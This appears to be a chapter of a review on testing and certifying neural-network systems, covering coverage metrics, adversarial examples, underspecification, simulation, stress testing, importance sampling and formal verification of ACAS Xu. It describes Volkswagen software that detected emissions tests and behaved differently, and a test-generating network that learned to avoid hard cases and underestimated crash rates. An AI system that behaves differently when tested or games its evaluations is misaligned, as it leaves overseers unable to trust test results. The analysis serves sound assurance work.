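Researchers have tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks by counting neurons instead of lines of code. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. Full neuron coverage is harder to reach than full code coverage. Together, the 10,000 test images in MNIST activated only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three digit-reading networks. The test set for a malware detector did activate every neuron, but that does not mean it revealed every fault.

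Most of the evidence suggests that tests with higher coverage do not find more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that increasing coverage led to tests that revealed fewer defects and looked less natural. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that sets of tests uncovered, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of faults. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still judged that neural coverage provides limited evidence about the safety of a whole system.

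The likely reason is that a neuron has no agreed meaning. When a programmer writes "if the object is close", the condition divides the inputs into two groups that matter for the task, so tests that leave out either group are incomplete. A neuron also divides the inputs into two groups, but nobody chose the division, and a dangerous input may fall in the same group as thousands of harmless ones.

### Adversarial examples

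Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network gives a different answer. This means engineers can't assume that a neural network behaves similarly under similar conditions, as they often do with other systems when they infer, for example, that a bridge that holds at 10 tonnes and at 20 will hold at 15.

A simplified network shows how this can happen. Suppose that it computes a single score by multiplying each of 784 pixels by a weight and adding the results. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Now change every pixel by 0.01. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about

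0.01 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.028

An attacker who knows the weights can brighten each pixel with a positive weight and darken each one with a negative weight. All the changes then push the same way, and the score moves by

0.01 × 0.1 × 784 = 0.784

That is 28 times as much, although no pixel has changed more than before. The ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it would be about 600 at SMIRK's image size. Real networks are more complex, but many behave roughly like a weighted sum when the changes are very small. This also explains why a tester who adds random noise to images can find nothing wrong with a network that an attacker could easily fool.

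*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) divided the input space as finely as coverage measures do and found adversarial examples throughout it, rather than in a few regions that a better measure might isolate. Natural images were very sparse. The paper attributes the earlier successes of high-coverage testing mainly to the test generators' search for adversarial examples, with little contribution from coverage itself.

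How much adversarial examples matter for safety depends on the bound the developer wants. Rain and dirt are unlikely to change every pixel in the worst possible way, so adversarial examples may add almost nothing to the failure rate in ordinary use. But a single one would disprove a claim that the detector never misses a pedestrian under small changes to the image. If someone might attack the machine deliberately, the failure rate in ordinary use no longer measures the risk, and freezing the network helps the attacker. Anyone who buys one car can search its network for an attack for as long as necessary, and an attack that works on that car is likely to work on every other car with the same version.

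### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two networks can pass the same test equally well and still differ in ways that matter. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) call the cause underspecification, which means that the training process does not enforce every requirement the developers have in mind.

A model of an epidemic gives a simple example. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and D the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people I grows as

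dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Data from the first weeks determine only the difference β − 1/D. This difference is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two versions fit the early data equally well. Yet the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 4.5%. The choice between them depends on where the fitting procedure started.

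D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same effect in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and completed its training 30 times with different random choices. They tested all the networks on ordinary photographs, on strongly corrupted versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

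| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks scored almost the same as one another on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, the spread in their scores was more than twenty times as wide, and the best and worst of 50 such networks would typically differ by about ten percentage points. Scores on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which networks would do better on corrupted ones. The larger networks were much more accurate, but their scores still spread out on corrupted photographs.

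Networks with equal scores also disagreed on many individual photographs. Two ResNet-50 networks gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs on average, and for 51% of those in ObjectNet. An update can therefore leave the test score unchanged and still introduce errors on many inputs that the previous version handled correctly.

The researchers also tested ten versions of a network that detects eye disease. The versions differed more on images from a type of camera not used in their training than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from that camera is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). The evidence from ten networks for skin conditions is weaker. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of that variation. The researchers call their one suggestive result, for skin type IV, exploratory.

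Jordan's later experiments narrowed the claim. Across 60,000 training runs on a collection of small images, networks trained from some seeds scored more than a percentage point higher than others. But when Jordan split the test images into two halves, the best quarter of the networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their high scores were almost entirely luck. Jordan then trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and estimated that the standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. The seed therefore makes little difference under conditions like those in training, but starts to matter when conditions change.

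Le and Cao found a much larger effect when they measured resistance to adversarial examples. They trained ten small networks to read MNIST digits, all with an accuracy close to 99.5%. For each of 100 images, a verification program had five minutes to prove that altering the pixels by less than a small limit could not change the network's answer. On average it succeeded for 54% of the images, but the standard deviation between networks was 29 percentage points. An image without a proof is not necessarily vulnerable, since the program may have run out of time. Even so, a developer who knew only the accuracy could not have guessed which of these networks would be easy to verify.

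A developer could train many networks, choose the most robust one and freeze it. Le and Cao object that this treats luck as a design method. In their digit networks, a high score on half of the images predicted a high score on the other half, but in networks that look for frost on Mars, it predicted little. Their objection is strong against claims about new images, but the proofs already obtained for the chosen network remain valid as long as it stays frozen.

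Freezing therefore helps, because a developer who has stress-tested a network can keep using it. Each retrained version is a new random outcome of training, so it needs the stress tests again. Retraining also makes versions harder to compare. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that differences between random seeds increase the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging network is better than another.

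### Do frozen parameters freeze behaviour?

A frozen machine can still have a memory, such as SMIRK's list of rejected objects. We can write such a machine as two functions:

y = f(x, s; θ)
s′ = g(x, s; θ)

The machine's action depends on its current input and its stored state, which it updates after each step. Freezing the parameters fixes the rules for choosing actions and updating the state, but the state itself keeps changing. Testers therefore have to cover histories as well as inputs. With only ten distinguishable situations at each step, there are 10^20 possible histories after twenty steps.

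Even a very simple stored state can let one early mistake affect a system's later behaviour, although its neural networks have not changed. Luettig and colleagues describe ADIMA, an experimental aircraft system that uses small neural networks to identify which lights are connected to it. It does this at start-up, stores the result and controls each device accordingly. If it mistakes another device for a light, it can keep sending that device the wrong commands, which the safety assessment classes as a potential fire hazard. A delivery robot that stores a map has the same weakness on a larger scale, since a doorway recorded in the wrong place can affect every later trip.

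Large networks can adapt to a new task from examples or experience in their input, without changing their parameters. This is called in-context adaptation. LocoFormer, a controller for walking and wheeled robots that Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal presented in 2025, has a memory long enough to span several attempts. It can control robots that were not in its training and adjust to added weight or a failed motor. In some extreme cases, the robot fell in early attempts but moved better in later ones. To an observer this looks like learning in service, but a check of the parameters would show no change.

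Such a machine doesn't fit neatly into either of the FAA's categories. Its parameters come from training before release, which makes it learned AI, but it also adapts in the operating environment, which is how the roadmap describes learning AI. The practical arguments for freezing the parameters also weaken, because two robots with identical parameters and different histories may behave differently, and investigators cannot replay an accident without the stored state.

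Limiting a learning robot's memory can restore much of the assurance that testing gives for a machine with fixed behaviour. If the robot clears its memory at the start of every shift, each shift begins from the same tested state, and its behaviour can depend on at most one shift of experience. But the robot also loses anything useful it has learned, such as how a worn wheel handles. If the memory has to last, developers can record it, restrict what may enter it and test the robot from many different starting states.

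### A fixed program that recognised its test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show that a program can be fixed and still make its test results worthless. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting about 482,000 cars with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the agency, the software recognised a test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. In a laboratory test, the car drives on rollers through a standard sequence of speeds and nobody steers. When the signals matched this pattern, the software switched the emissions controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

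The cars ran the same code in the laboratory and on the road, and repeating the official test would have given the same clean result every time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while driving on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a test can mislead in the same way by accident. If every test differs from real use in a way the machine's sensors can detect, the machine's behaviour may depend on that difference. Simulated pedestrians, for example, may have cleaner outlines than real ones, and a detector could come to rely on those outlines. Testers can reduce this risk by varying details they would normally hold constant, and by running some tests under conditions the machine cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

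### Size, specification and change

Freezing a machine's behaviour deals with only one obstacle to certification, which is that the machine may change. A frozen machine may still be too large to analyse, and its developers may still be unable to say precisely what it should do. A small machine that learns can avoid both problems.

Imagine a simplified speed controller. Let e be the gap between the desired and the actual speed, and k the one number that the controller adjusts as it drives. The car's response b depends on its load and the slope of the road. At each step,

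new e = (1 − bk) × e

Suppose that b always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and that a few lines of ordinary code keep k between 0.2 and 1.2. Then bk lies between 0.1 and 1.8, and the factor 1 − bk lies between −0.8 and 0.9. The gap therefore shrinks by at least 10% at every step, whatever the controller has learned and in whatever order, including in histories that no tester would think of.

The guarantee depends on its assumptions. If a heavy trailer or a steep hill took b to 2, outside its range, the factor could reach −1.4, and the gap would then grow with every step. Real adaptive controllers adjust more numbers and need harder proofs. But engineers can state these assumptions in a sentence and measure whether they hold. No comparably short argument covers SMIRK's detector, even though its parameters are fixed.

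Shrinking the network does not necessarily solve the separate problem of specifying what it should do. The Collins network replaces an existing algorithm whose answers can serve as a reference, but there is no such reference for recognising a pedestrian. Luettig and colleagues explain that developers of learned systems specify behaviour indirectly, through data sets and performance measures. A network required to recognise an object 98% of the time can meet that requirement and still fail dangerously in the other 2%, and the requirement does not describe what those failures may look like.

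Very large networks have both problems. Zheng and colleagues report that foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that some robots now use for perception and planning, are very hard to verify directly because of their size and missing specifications. They recommend proving properties of the smaller components around these models instead. A rule that only forbade learning in service would exclude the speed controller even though a short proof exists for it, and would still allow a frozen foundation model that nobody has a proof for.

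## How do engineers search for failures before release?

Developers have to test a frozen machine that nobody can prove correct, but they can search for failures deliberately instead of running it and waiting for something to go wrong. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The survey leaves showing that no failures remain to formal verification. Black-box methods, which try inputs and observe what the machine does, might need infinitely many trials to show this.

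Most of the methods developers use only find failures. If engineers discover that a car's emergency brake doesn't respond to a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, they can repair that fault, but they still don't know how many people the car would have hit per million miles or how many other faults the brake has.

### Replaying recorded drives

The cheapest method is to feed recordings from real roads into a new version of the software and compare its planned path with the one the human driver took. Nobody is at risk, and engineers can repeat the test exactly. It can reveal regressions from the previous version and objects that the detector misses.

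Replaying a recorded drive cannot show where the machine's own actions would have led, because every frame shows the road from the human driver's position. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second steers half a degree too far to the left. It would drift 17 centimetres in one second and 87 centimetres in five, but in the replay the drift never builds up. *ZYT-World* (2026) makes this criticism of "open-loop" tests in general. *WorldOcc* (2026) adds that their scores correlate poorly with results from closed-loop tests, in which the machine's actions affect what it sees next.

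Engineers can run a partly closed-loop test, in which the test car moves freely while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. But if the test car brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind does not react, so it drives into the test car. *CausalDrive* (2026) reports significantly fewer of these "ghost" collisions in a simulator whose traffic responds to the test car.

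### Scenario catalogues and test tracks

A scenario catalogue is a list of situations that the machine must handle, such as a car cutting in at a given speed and distance. Everyone can see what the tests cover, and engineers can add each failure they find as a test for later versions. But Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, point out that catalogues drawn from crash databases contain only the crashes of human drivers. A learned detector might fail in situations where people rarely do, for example by braking for a pedestrian printed on the back of a bus.

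Catalogues also grow quickly. SMIRK's empty road allowed 2,430 combinations of features. Three more features with ten values each, such as weather, traffic and road surface, would raise that to 2.43 million. Testing every pair of values, as SMIRK's developers did, keeps the number of tests manageable but can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, and any catalogue omits situations that nobody thought of. The share of scenarios that a machine passes is also a poor guide to its failure rate unless testers know how often each scenario occurs in use.

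Engineers can run some of these scenarios with a real machine on a closed track. This can expose faults that are hard to simulate, such as a noisy sensor or a brake that responds late, but the most dangerous scenarios are too risky to stage. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes the same restriction in flight tests of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Test crews fly a small number of scripted encounters in which the aircraft always stay safely apart, so they cannot test the system in the near-collisions it is meant to prevent.

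One compromise is mixed reality, in which a real vehicle drives on a real track among virtual obstacles that it can hit without harm. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared three substitutes with fully real driving: pure simulation, vehicle hardware connected to a simulator, and mixed reality. Mixed reality came closest to real driving on every measure and was the only substitute to reproduce the real system's failures.

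### Simulation and its gap from reality

Simulation lets engineers repeat a rare and dangerous event thousands of times, on many computers at once. Its results depend on models of the road, traffic, sensors and vehicle. If those models are wrong, the simulator can miss real failures or produce false alarms, which lead engineers to investigate faults in the simulator instead of the machine. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reports that failures found in simulation may carry over only partly to the physical vehicle.

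In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), engineers from several companies said that lighting, shadows and reflections are costly to reproduce. One engineer added that a network may behave differently once developers have converted and compressed it for the car's smaller computer.

Some developers now use learned simulators (also called world models). These are neural networks that take recent camera images and the car's planned movement and generate the images the car would see next. The driving software responds to those images, and the cycle repeats. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), a test starts with a real recording of the moments before a failure. The software under test then takes control, and the simulator generates what follows. Engineers can use this to see whether the failure recurs and whether a new version of the software fixes it. Learned simulators can also create scenes nobody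 has recorded. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) lists one system designed specifically to generate rare accidents.

A simulator can produce realistic pictures and still be inaccurate. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a stricter standard, set by earlier work on robots, that a simulator's results should agree with those of real trials. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports such a comparison for six versions of the driving software made by Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics and car company. The rankings from a learned simulator and from real cars largely agreed for hazardous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. (The signs are presumably negative because a good score in the simulator goes with fewer bad events on the road.) But with only six versions, the 95% confidence interval for the stronger correlation runs from about −0.24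 to −0.99. A simulator that ranks the versions correctly can also still give the wrong failure rate for each one.

The other paper, *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), gave the same driving software real images and the simulator's versions of them. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decisions to go or stop matched on 99.0% of frames. In the paper's simulations, the software makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, so a 1% disagreement rate would produce about one discrepancy per minute of driving.

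Developers also train driving software in these simulators, so the software can learn their errors. If a simulator wrongly lets cars stop quickly on wet roads, the software may learn to brake late there. A test in the same simulator will not reveal the mistake, but a test in a separate simulator or on a real wet road could.

### Adaptive stress testing

Random simulation spends most of its runs on uneventful journeys. Directed search instead uses the result of each run to make the next one more dangerous. But almost any machine will fail if conditions are dangerous enough. For instance, an oncoming car can always swerve across the line too late for any automatic driver to avoid it. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely path to a failure.

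In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, which a US standards body accepted in 2018 as the successor to TCAS. Both systems instruct pilots to climb, descend or hold their course, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The researchers defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

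In an ordinary simulation, a random number generator determines how the pilots fly from one second to the next. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm takes over those random choices and receives a reward for each:

- log p(x | s) at each step of the encounter
- R if the encounter ends in a near-collision
- −d if it ends without one

Here x is what the pilots do, s is the current situation, and p(x | s) is how likely pilots are to do x in that situation. R is a fixed bonus and d is the closest distance between the aircraft. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely path to failure has the highest total. The distance penalty guides the algorithm before it has found any failure, because a miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by 3,000.

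The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not read. The algorithm therefore controls the encounter only through seeds, the numbers that start the random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter. The search, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, it follows seeds it has already tried. At each point it picks the one with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / m), where Q is the average total reward that followed that seed, N is the number of visits to that point, m is the number of times it chose that seed there, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds that it has seldom tried.
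2. At intervals it adds a new seed, then finishes the encounter with random ones.
3. It adds up the rewards and updates Q for the seeds it followed.

The algorithm ran 2,000 rounds for each two-aircraft encounter and returned the best path it had seen. It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and the algorithm then steered the pilots towards it.

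In one of these near-collisions, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below. Another kind of near-collision involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so one aircraft can receive contradictory messages from the other two. Normally that aircraft stays level while the others climb or descend around it, but in these cases all three received contradictory messages and none moved out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

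An unsuccessful search is inconclusive. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, either no near-collision was possible or the algorithm failed to find one. The simulation also used perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures caused by sensor noise or by a pilot who ignored an instruction.

Engineers can use the same method to look for regressions. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side on the same seeds and rewarded the algorithm for making one fail but not the other. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. ACAS X is still safer overall, with a 17% to 54% lower risk of near-collision than TCAS in separate studies of large sets of simulated encounters.

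Directed searches tend to converge on a single kind of failure, according to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023). Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, report that searches based on reinforcement learning keep returning to failures they have already found. Engineers can repair the fault and search again, but each repair creates a new version of the system, and finding some faults does not show whether others remain.

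### Importance sampling

A directed search makes failures more common by an unknown amount, so nobody can turn its count of failures into a rate. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common by a known amount and then corrects for it. If Pr(x) is the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure probability after n runs is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ 1(xᵢ) × Pr(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

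As before, 1(x) is one for a failure and zero otherwise. The ratio Pr/q is the weight of a run, so a failure in a situation that the test made 10,000 times more common counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

Suppose that an emergency brake fails only when the sun is low and a child runs out from between parked cars. Each condition occurs independently in one encounter in a thousand, so the brake fails once in a million encounters. To estimate that with a relative standard error of 10%, plain simulation needs about 100 million runs, because it has to produce about 100 failures. Now let the simulator make each condition occur in one run in ten. The brake fails in 1% of runs, and each failure has a weight of (0.001/0.1)² = 0.0001. After 10,000 runs there are again about 100 failures, and the estimate is

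100 × 0.0001 / 10,000 = 0.000001

That answer is correct and just as precise, with a ten-thousandth of the runs. The method works so well here because every failure has the same weight. If the weights vary widely, a few runs can dominate the total. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an estimate with infinite variance.

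To choose q, engineers need to know roughly where the failures are. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends searching for the likely failure region, concentrating the tests there, and calculating the failure probability. But if the search misses one kind of failure, the calculated probability can be badly wrong without any warning.

Suppose the crosswinds that an automatic landing system faces follow a bell curve centred on zero. The system fails if the wind from the right exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which happens about once in a million landings, or if the wind from the left exceeds 4.3, which happens about 8.5 times in a million. Engineers who know only about the first failure centre their simulated winds on 4.75 standard deviations from the right. About half of their runs then fail, and their estimate of the failure rate soon settles at one in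 a million with a small margin of error. The true rate is almost ten times as high. A dangerous wind from the left is more than nine standard deviations from the centre of the simulated winds, so the engineers would need over 10^19 runs, on average, to see one.

The formula is unbiased here because the test could in principle produce every wind, but the estimate is correct on average only if we count runs that will never happen in practice. Arief and colleagues prove that a sampler which misses one failure region in this way will very probably give too low an estimate, while its measured error stays small enough to make that estimate look trustworthy. More runs of the same kind will not expose the mistake.

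*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) proposes a safeguard that deliberately overestimates the failure region, so that the result is an upper limit on the risk. The safeguard assumes that making any condition harsher never turns a failure into a success. That may be reasonable for wind speed or braking distance, but camera images have no such simple scale. The paper also shows that other common methods can underestimate the risk without anyone detecting it, even when the assumption holds.

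### Dense reinforcement learning

Traffic is a much harder case than crosswind because a crash depends on what many vehicles do over many seconds. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), trained simulated traffic to test a self-driving car. The surrounding vehicles usually behave like human drivers in recorded data, but at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The more unusual the move, the less weight the formula above gives to any resulting crash.

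The network is difficult to train because almost everything in ordinary traffic is irrelevant to crashes. The researchers discarded the moments when no nearby vehicle could affect the risk, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment, and trained only on the rest. An ordinary learning algorithm made no progress on the same problem.

Feng and colleagues also found that when the network learned from tests it had designed, it could avoid testing crashes that were hard to evaluate, and the estimated crash rate came out too low. They prevented this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule, under which the chosen vehicle made a dangerous move 1% of the time.

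The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
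| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The simulated results have strong support. On the two-lane motorway, the researchers also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, and the weighted crash rates agreed with the rates from those tests for each type of crash. The paper's headline speed-up is 1,000 to 100,000 times, but the upper end comes from the track tests, which used a simplified traffic model because the detailed one would still have required around 10,000 laps. The larger figures therefore do not show how much the method would speed up testing in realistic traffic.

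All the speed-ups are measured against simulated traffic, and the crash rates apply only to that traffic. The traffic model is based on driving data from two University of Michigan programmes. If real drivers cut in dangerously ten times as often as they do in the model, the estimated rate of those crashes will be ten times too low, however many runs the engineers make. The tests varied the road layout and the movement of other vehicles but not, for example, the weather. On the tracks, the real car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so its cameras never had to detect them. The results therefore cover how the car plans and moves, but not the learned perception that makes systems like SMIRK hard to certify.

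### Supervised trials in the real environment

Before release, developers try the machine in its real environment with someone ready to take over. Trial flights of the airliner version of ACAS X lasted nine months and took place across the United States. Trials like these involve real sensors, real weather and people who behave in ways that no model predicted. If a trial reveals a situation missing from the catalogue, engineers can add it and vary it in simulation.

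Supervised trials are short compared with the life of a fleet, so by the 3/n rule they can rule out only fairly high failure rates. And when a safety driver takes over, nobody knows whether the car would have crashed, so engineers have to reconstruct the moment in a simulator and accept the simulator's errors.

Shadow mode is a safer kind of trial, in which a learned component runs in a vehicle and records its decisions but controls nothing. Developers can collect evidence this way from ordinary journeys but, as with a replay, they cannot see what would have happened if the vehicle had acted on those decisions.

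Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, warn against pooling such evidence into a single failure rate. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 5% in heavy rain, and 2% of encounters happen in heavy rain. Its overall miss rate is about 0.2%, which hides that it misses pedestrians fifty times as often in heavy rain as in clear weather. Herd and colleagues instead divide the operating domain into situations and estimate the failure rate, with its uncertainty, separately for each. When they applied this method to a camera-based detector, they found weaknesses and gaps in the data that the pooled rate had hidden. The method requires more testing. If only 2% of encounters happen in heavy rain, a fleet needs fifty times as many encounters to bound the failure rate in heavy rain as tightly as a pooled rate.

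## Can mathematical proof cover what testing misses?

Formal verification can prove that no input in a stated set violates a stated property, because it calculates with the whole set at once. A directed search tries inputs one at a time and can only find failures.

### How a proof covers every input

Consider a tiny network with two inputs:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

As before, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a and b can each take any value between 0 and 1, and we want to know how large y can get. Testing a million pairs would give a million values of y, but no guarantee about the pairs in between.

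The simplest method of proof, interval arithmetic, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of b − a. This proves that y, the sum of the two ReLUs, lies between 0 and 2 for all of the infinitely many inputs.

That bound is correct but loose, because y is the distance between a and b and never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic gives a higher bound because it bounds the two terms separately, although they can never both be large. If the safety requirement were that y stays below 1.5, this proof attempt would fail even though the network meets the requirement.

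Splitting the problem into cases tightens the bound:

- If a ≥ b, the second term is zero and y = a − b, which is at most 1.
- If a < b, the first term is zero and y = b − a, which is also at most 1.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so y is at most 1. But each additional ReLU can be on or off, which can double the number of cases, so 300 ReLUs can produce about 2 × 10^90. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network, and finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists consider intractable.

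Modern verifiers avoid most of the splitting by using sloping lines instead of fixed ranges. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both terms of the tiny network with their lines gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

Here a and b cancel, and the bound is exact without any splitting. In a larger network the lines leave some slack, so the verifier splits some of the ReLUs into cases and recalculates the lines.

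### ACAS Xu: a table compressed into 45 networks

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its designers calculated the best advice and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that it would not fit on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

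There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters.

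Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, which also give advice in all the situations between the simulated ones. Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates a property. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate unknowns, temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function, and corrects them one ReLU at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve the rest.

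The table shows the main results.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
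| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network checked |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network checked |

Counting four more properties that each concerned one network, Reluplex produced a total of 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and timed out on five queries. The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable because the engineers had specified the wrong property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The failure in the last row was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy there, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

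### Correct decisions that still lead to a collision

Each of these properties concerns a single decision. One requires that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. A controller that alternated between strong left and strong right every second would satisfy it, but the aircraft would never turn more than three degrees from its original course. To prove that aircraft don't collide, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, because each piece of advice changes the network's next input.

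In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) made assumptions that favoured the system: sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every instruction immediately, and the intruder flew in a straight line at constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

They worked backwards from the collisions. For each one, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advice that led there, and repeated this until no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were out of range of each other. To keep the number of positions finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This divided the possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups.

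The search usually found a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the direction to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of a range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

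Random simulation found such cases much less efficiently. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, an average of 17 in 1.5 million random encounters ended in a collision. When the vertical separation was shrinking, about one in 20 million did. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, no collision involved an aircraft that was using the system and flying faster than about 500 km/h, but the backward search found one at about 970 km/h.

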